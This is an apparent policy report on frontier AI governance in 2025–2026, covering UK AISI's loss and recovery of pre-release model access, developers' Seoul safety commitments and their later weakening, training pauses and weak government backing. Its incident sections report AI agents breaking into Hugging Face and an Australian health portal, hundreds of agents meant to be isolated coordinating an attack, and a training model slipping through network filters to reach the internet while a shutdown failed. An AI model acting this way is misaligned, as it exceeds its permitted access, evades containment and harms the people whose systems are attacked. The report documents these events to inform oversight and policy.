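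In November 2025 this method suggested that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by almost three in a year. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would multiply it by almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than either trend predicted. UK AISI did not yet know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

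Part of the uncertainty comes from the tests. UK AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. UK AISI capped Mythos Preview at 2.5 million tokens a task to keep results comparable with older models. The model still completed all six tasks every time, so its limit lay beyond the hardest one. UK AISI said it was building harder ranges, with active defences.

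Another limitation of simulated networks is that they contain only the machines the testers put there. In its account of the April tests, the AI Security Institute said it would also track how well people using AI find flaws in real-world systems and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks meant to expose weaknesses.

### Washington starts to decide who gets access

While the British testers worked on harder tests, the US government took more control over who could use the models. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all its customers (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

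According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company replied that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that, four days after the order, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Early access let UK AISI look for risks, but it gave the British government no say in whether British customers could use the models afterwards.

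Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

In August two unnamed sources told CNBC that the government now had to approve the lists of organisations to which Anthropic and OpenAI gave their most sensitive models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the White House called participation voluntary. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that officials were also preparing a security review of new models before release. The review would cover only closed models, which developers keep under tight control and which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build.

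### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model to test before launch. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute's pre-launch testing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials told the Financial Times they feared American companies were becoming protectionist.

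Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote on 9 September that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model. That word implies that the company chose freely, but later reports put this in doubt. Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. It added that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible". It did not explain why British testers had to wait.

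UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that UK AISI still received some of the world's most capable models before release and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. It cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

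According to Stan, Anthropic would not discuss the report with Politico, OpenAI did not comment to Bloomberg, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. Politico wrote only that Anthropic "appears" to have gone along with the request. The timing and Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government are consistent with the request being the reason UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, but nobody has confirmed this on the record.

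It is also unclear which other models the request affected. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to these launches and said Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Neither company confirmed this.

The British government avoided public criticism. It said in a statement that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The timing was embarrassing because Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had spent that week at the United Nations in New York arguing that UK AISI should have a leading role in AI safety.

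The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The next day, Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

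Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's first report and the Telegraph's report of the reversal. The interruption may have been longer, because UK AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico first reported it.

Narayan's announcement did not confirm that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The only model he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. Ministers had never publicly admitted a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express pointed out, so they had no need to specify what access Britain had regained.

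### The American security rationale

The senior administration official told Politico that the request was made because the White House wanted to review new models and make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was "because they're American companies", and that the administration had followed the same policy for every new frontier model.

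The first part of this argument is serious. A model like Mythos can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Whoever has it first can repair their own systems before others learn where the flaws are, and each new group of users makes a leak more likely. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, it was reasonable for officials to ask who should handle such models and in what order.

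The claim of a consistent policy is harder to accept, because UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before they were released or announced. The official's statement would still be true if American officials had finished their own reviews first in each case. They may have, but there is no public evidence of it. If they did, the British would have noticed little difference until an American review took longer than usual.

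Waiting can also weaken American security. British testers have helped to find jailbreaks in American models, and the resulting fixes protect American users too. As eWeek observed, a later review can still uncover problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. If CAISI and UK AISI tested a model at the same time, they would be more likely to catch a flaw that one team had overlooked. Officials would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of giving a close ally's testers a dangerous model a few weeks earlier.

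### Permission from a company and from its government

When a developer refuses access, an institute can usually test the model after its public release. UK AISI could test Claude Opus 5.5 this way, though without special versions or inside information. This was not possible for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had never put it on general sale. Developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so institutes lose this option when an outside test would be most useful.

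UK AISI's access had always depended on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and would need legislation to get it. After the events of 2026, access also depended on the developer's home government not objecting. Anthropic and OpenAI might each have been willing to give UK AISI a model but still have withheld it to avoid a quarrel with the White House. A Greek account of Politico's article, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, described the companies as having to choose between the two.

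Formally, the White House had only made a request. But three months earlier the same administration had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models, and the company had obeyed within hours or days. A firm with that experience would not treat a White House request as optional. Some press reports also treated the request as a requirement. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit, describes a policy that "required White House approval first".

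Other foreign bodies are in a similar position. In September, Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5, the older version of the model that UK AISI lacked. An agency with access only to an older model can still learn a good deal about the threat, but it cannot help correct the new model before launch.

Britain recovered its access through diplomacy. According to NDTV Profit, the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III where ministers and technology executives talked. UK AISI's expertise presumably helped, since American companies and officials can benefit from its work, but the institute had the same expertise when it stopped receiving the models in September. Asked on 12 October whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident UK AISI could test the latest models. He based this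 on "the conversations we've had", and conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

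## Have developers kept the promises they made?

Developers have kept only some of the promises they made at the Seoul summit. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, though most of these leave the hardest decisions to the company. Four leading developers have since weakened their pledges to stop work when safeguards fall short. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents also broke into other organisations' systems that summer, and in two cases the victims, rather than OpenAI, made the breach public.

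### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Ten were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

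More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, puts the number of later signatories at four in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

An archive copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows how specific the promises were. Each company undertook to:

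- publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them;
- describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the threshold;
- tell the public how it is doing all this, unless disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

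Suppose a company decides it could not tolerate a model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model comes close, the company adds safeguards and tests those too. If the safeguards fail, the company must not release the model and may have to stop developing it.

This is firmer than the Hiroshima Code, which has no stopping point. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguards. Governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", and the text doesn't name anyone to check the result. Companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

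### Who published a framework

A month after the Paris deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published policies, including a draft from xAI. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found that most of the sixteen original signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. It named Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework.

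The chipmaker NVIDIA brought the number of companies with published safety frameworks to twelve by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung appear in neither group. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

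Developers did not always keep to the frameworks they published. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues describe this sequence and add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. The timing does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can delete it a month after a model exceeds it.

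### Three attempts to score the promises

Researchers have tried to measure compliance more systematically. The earliest of the three main studies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers eight promises that companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. These promises are older than the Seoul commitments, but the Seoul signatories reaffirmed much the same list, including outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting.

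| | Companies | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wang and colleagues** | The 16 that signed the White House commitments | 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on what companies had published by the end of 2024 | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
| **Stelling and colleagues** | The 12 with a published framework | 65 weighted criteria, based only on the text of the framework | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
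| **Future of Life Institute** | Nine leading developers | 37 indicators, based on public evidence and a company survey up to 3 June 2026; seven experts gave the grades | Anthropic highest with C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

The 53% and the 18% measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point whenever they found adequate public evidence that it had done what an indicator described. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the French non-profit SaferAI, compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. They accept that this is a demanding standard, but they calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. An unrealistic standard is therefore not the only reason for the low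 scores.

The averages can also be misleading. In the White House study, companies scored highest on watermarking audio and images, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no such content received the points automatically. They scored very badly on protecting model weights, for which Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference is exactly what results from giving one company, Palantir, either no marks or full marks. With only sixteen companies, a single judgement like this can move an average by six points. Two scorers working separately agreed on about three-quarters of the marks before discussing the rest.

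Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, both through their agreements with the American AI safety institute, now CAISI.

The weaknesses in the frameworks are more consistent. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they mostly used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Many wrote that they "may consider" pausing, without making clear who could require it.

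The expert reviewers in the 2026 index raised similar complaints about thresholds and authority. At OpenAI, for example, company leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute listed the signatories Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on theirs.

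Neither organisation is disinterested. The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group, and SaferAI helped G42 to write the framework that came third in SaferAI's own ranking, which the researchers disclosed. The two organisations' rankings also differ in places. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the following year the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Google's framework above Meta's.

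### What a published document can prove

A company's framework is good evidence of what it has promised. Anyone can check whether it contains a threshold, compare it with the previous version, or see whether a promised report was published.

A company's published framework is limited evidence of what happens inside the company. The framework may set a threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it, or name an auditor who lacks the skill or independence to find problems. Staff may also ignore the framework. A company with strong security, meanwhile, may say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Stelling and colleagues therefore warn that they may underrate careful companies that publish little and overrate careless ones that write well.

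The 2026 index draws on more evidence but has the same problem. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and the institute could not verify their answers. An outsider would need to see internal records to know whether a developer ran a test before a release, or what its managers did with the result.

### Stopping when safeguards fall short

The most important promise in the Seoul text is not to develop or deploy an unsafe model. That promise has no exception for competition, but the companies have since written exceptions into their own policies.

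Anthropic made the best-known change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had also left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to rivals, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had retreated too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

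There is a reasonable argument for such an exception. If a careful developer stops and less careful ones carry on, the less careful ones may end up with the most capable models. But every company can make this argument about its rivals. One of the index's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The exception is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to stop at a certain level of risk, whatever their rivals were doing. Companies can point to the clause that lets their approaches evolve, but it appears to be about developments in the science.

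In early summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if companies in several countries, including China, did so together. Within weeks, OpenAI had unilaterally stopped some of its work.

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on 18 August, gave two reasons for the pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's own framework. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its later account, *Path to Astra* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing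 Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

These steps used computing power and interrupted work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

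OpenAI paused work again in September, after a model in training found a gap in the network filters on the 20th and used it to consult an outside chatbot while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI itself decided that its new protections were sufficient. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls, and the researchers had not yet confirmed that all of them were fixed when 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* reported the restart.

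Anthropic weakened its promise in February and paused some training in August, and OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals. The companies showed more restraint than their written policies suggested they would. That is to their credit, but it does not mean they kept the Seoul promise. Security failures prompted most of the restraint, and the companies chose what to pause, for how long and on what evidence to restart.

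Astra is a closer test of the Seoul commitments, because OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, limiting its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group. The Seoul text allows this if safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. OpenAI judged that they did, but a company that wanted to release a model regardless could say the same.

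By 18 November OpenAI was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company's safety advisers and a board committee "may" review these decisions. This delay is the strongest evidence so far that a frontier developer will give up revenue when a model falls short of its safety standards, though again only OpenAI knows how far the model fell short.

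### Who found out about the incidents of 2026

The Seoul signatories promised to "work toward information sharing", and the G7's Hiroshima Code is almost as loose on incidents. Company policies add little. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in its 2026 survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not reduced. To comply with laws in California and the EU, Anthropic had drawn up written procedures for classifying incidents and reporting them to authorities.

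OpenAI's agents attacked the Hugging Face platform between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). No reporting rule could have made OpenAI disclose its role before then, because the company was not yet aware of it.

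Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published reports alongside OpenAI's on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This is far more detail than any company has given in a Hiroshima report. But outside investigators need the developer's records to study agents' messages and reasoning, so they depend on its cooperation. None of the three international initiatives has its own investigators.

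Less is public about the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the health data site that an OpenAI agent entered in June. Officials disclosed it three months later. Whether OpenAI failed to report it properly depends on when the company discovered the intrusion and when it told the Australian government. If it told officials promptly and they kept the breach quiet while repairing the portal, private reporting worked. If it knew for weeks without telling them, it fell well short of what the G7 asked for. A norm that specified a reporting deadline and who must be told would let the public distinguish these cases.

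OpenAI detected the problem much faster in September. Its monitoring system flagged the model's use of the outside chatbot within 15 minutes, and an employee began a review three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, because an automatic shutdown failed and staff were confused about what had happened. OpenAI had described the incident publicly by 25 September. These times come from OpenAI, and the incident was far smaller than the July attack, but they suggest the company had got better at noticing such problems. According to Exame, OpenAI had earlier acknowledged that it should have reacted sooner to failures of containment.

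Legal deadlines would not necessarily have covered any of this. California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Life Institute lists four kinds of event that qualify:

- someone gains access to model weights or alters them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
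- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A break-in that harms nobody could probably qualify only under the last of these. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board were deceiving anyone.

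### Why companies behaved well when they did

Several companies published safety policies, let outsiders investigate an attack and delayed models, but this does not show that the Seoul commitments caused any of these actions.

The Paris deadline is the best evidence that the international norm influenced companies. METR dates the first voluntary safety policies to September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the idea came from the companies. But only "several" companies had published a policy before sixteen promised to at Seoul, and eleven policies existed a month after the deadline. Without a deadline, some of those companies would probably have written their policies later or not at all.

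Law better explains some of the later changes. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic's incident procedures name the statutes.

Customers give companies more reason to keep some promises than others. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces, since a list of abilities also advertises the product. Reporting a near-miss does not attract buyers in the same way.

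Fear of liability and genuine alarm may both have contributed to the pauses of 2026. A developer whose agents attack other people's computers risks lawsuits and criminal inquiries. OpenAI's explanation stressed the danger of the models, but a company worried mainly about its reputation would probably have said the same.

The scoring studies cannot separate these causes because they have no comparison group. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their average of 53% shows how much signatories were visibly doing by the end of 2024, but not how much they would have done without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. The earlier start probably does not explain this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them. The researchers suspect that the first group's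 business already fitted the promises better, and the White House may have approached those companies first for that reason.

A proper test would score similar companies that did and did not sign, before and after the commitments were made. If the signatories' average rose from 40% to 60% while the others' rose from 20% to 35%, 15 of the signatories' 20 points might have come anyway from new laws, customer demand or a general change of attitude. The other five could be attributed to signing only if the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

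It is hard to test whether signing changed what frontier AI developers did, because most of the leading Western ones signed at once and new laws arrived soon afterwards. The 2026 index allows only a very rough comparison. Z.ai and Mistral signed in Seoul, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and none of the four has published a safety framework. In that category, the reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and failed Mistral and DeepSeek, so signing made no visible difference to the grades. But Z.ai and Mistral broke their promise to publish, so their grades are not evidence of whether the promise changed the companies that kept it.

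## Why has political backing been weak?

Political backing has been wide but weak. Most governments attend the meetings and sign the texts, but few have followed up with money or legal powers. Neither the United States nor China, whose companies build most of the leading models, has accepted international limits on those companies. A change of administration best explains why American support collapsed in 2025, but not why China and Britain have also held back.

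### Easy texts and harder ones

Judged by signatures alone, these efforts look like a success. More than 85 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, and most UN members took part in the Dialogue in Geneva that July. Yet the New Delhi endorsers made no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out. Five declarations since 2023 give a better idea of what each power will accept:

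| Declaration | US | UK | EU | Japan | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley**, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul** (ministers), May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Paris summit**, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **New Delhi**, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Paris Declaration**, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

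The Paris Declaration is the most demanding for developers and attracted the fewest governments. Nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with nine companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers also promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

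Even this text carries no penalties, and its request that developers support independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

Governments can also lose interest in initiatives they started. In May 2026 the OECD relaunched the Hiroshima questionnaire alongside a meeting of G7 ministers. A month later the G7 leaders had a working lunch with AI executives in Évian, France, but, as Brookings noted, their summit texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

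### The United States, from founder to opponent

Republican and Democratic administrations helped build the system that the current US administration rejects. Donald Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI the next year. Under Joe Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and supported a Council of Europe treaty. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes this history.

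The break came at the Paris summit in February 2025, when the United States declined to sign the closing statement even though it was not binding. Vice President JD Vance told other leaders that excessive regulation could kill a transformative sector "just as it's taking off", and warned them against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, a clear reference to China. French President Emmanuel Macron spoke next and defended global rules as part of AI's foundation, according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*.

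In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from its institute's name. In 2026 NIST also dropped the word from the name of a consortium of about 280 organisations that advises on measuring AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this change as part of a continuing shift. The consortium's subject has changed less than its name, since its new task groups still cover risks and chemical and biological security.

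American officials went further that September than they had in Paris and rejected global governance of AI outright. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates at the United Nations that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Axios, 2025). The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

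The United States still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration afterwards, and a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke at the Geneva session of the Dialogue. Brookings describes this as working-level participation, a little more than the "absence" that Aneja and Gupta criticised.

Trump himself went further on 22 September 2026, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A week later he welcomed a voluntary accord with leading American developers and praised their "tremendous self-policing", as CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported.

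Meanwhile, the American testing centre was losing staff and independence. Its director was dismissed within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press reported these details in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

In October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, now called CAISSI, to the White House. Reuters reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

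Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, because officials who work beside the president may have more say over a model's release but less freedom to publish their findings. The lack of published results already hurts institutes abroad.

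### The American case

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gave the fullest account of the administration's reasoning. Kratsios argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he said the world had left unrealised for decades. He also said that AI governance "must be local" because people's needs differ from place to place, and that international efforts tend either to be symbolic or to sacrifice self-determination.

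The security argument concerns China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It preferred to spread American norms by exporting American chips, models and services. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he called the alternative "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to new technology rather than build every part of it at home. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement at the summit in favour of a pro-growth approach.

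The administration is open to some cooperation. Helberg said the same month that officials were discussing joint work on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). They had not yet decided how to proceed.

Kratsios has a point about established companies, because a large developer can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than a start-up can. But this is an argument against expensive legal duties, and it applies much less to a voluntary questionnaire or shared testing methods. His argument about sovereignty also looked weaker after June 2026. He had promised in New Delhi four months earlier that American companies would build AI infrastructure for other countries and that "it's yours", but in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign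 user of two models.

### Britain's missing law

Britain started the summits, but it also refused to sign in Paris. The spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said only that the government signs initiatives it judges to be in the national interest. In the same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The new name stressed crime and national security, which were easier to defend in Washington than a broad idea of safety. The institute dropped less of its earlier work than the name suggests. It kept testing how well safeguards resist misuse, and in November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks of frontier AI.

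The UK's lack of a law regulating powerful AI models is a more serious sign of weak backing. Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The new government repeated a version of this promise in that July's King's Speech, which set out its planned legislation. Ministers originally planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to UK AISI for testing. They postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*.

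They then planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but it did not appear either. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained in March 2026 that twenty months had passed with "no bill, no consultation and very little comment". There was still no movement by September, two months after Andy Burnham became prime minister, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but it lacked government support and had little chance of becoming law.

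Public opinion does not explain the delay. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of British respondents said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks.

A narrow testing law might have helped UK AISI when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, because the institute would at least have had a legal claim to make. But the law might not have covered a model that Anthropic did not offer in Britain, and it might have given the company a legal duty that conflicted with a White House request.

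In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### The EU and Japan

The EU has a binding law, but it has tried to regulate AI and attract AI investment at the same time. At the Paris summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. In the summer of 2026, a senior Commission official, Roberto Viola, warned the Geneva Dialogue against a race to the bottom while the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months. Those rules mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as in hiring, so the delay is better evidence of the EU's political mood than of its powers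 over frontier models.

American pressure contributes to that mood. Helberg said in Brussels in April 2026 that European regulation was driving American companies away and creating a lasting technological lag. The EU joined Pax Silica two months later. When the US tried to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact in November, EU countries objected to its vague definitions and feared losing their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Yet only three of the EU's 27 members (France, Finland and the Netherlands) signed the Paris Declaration the same week.

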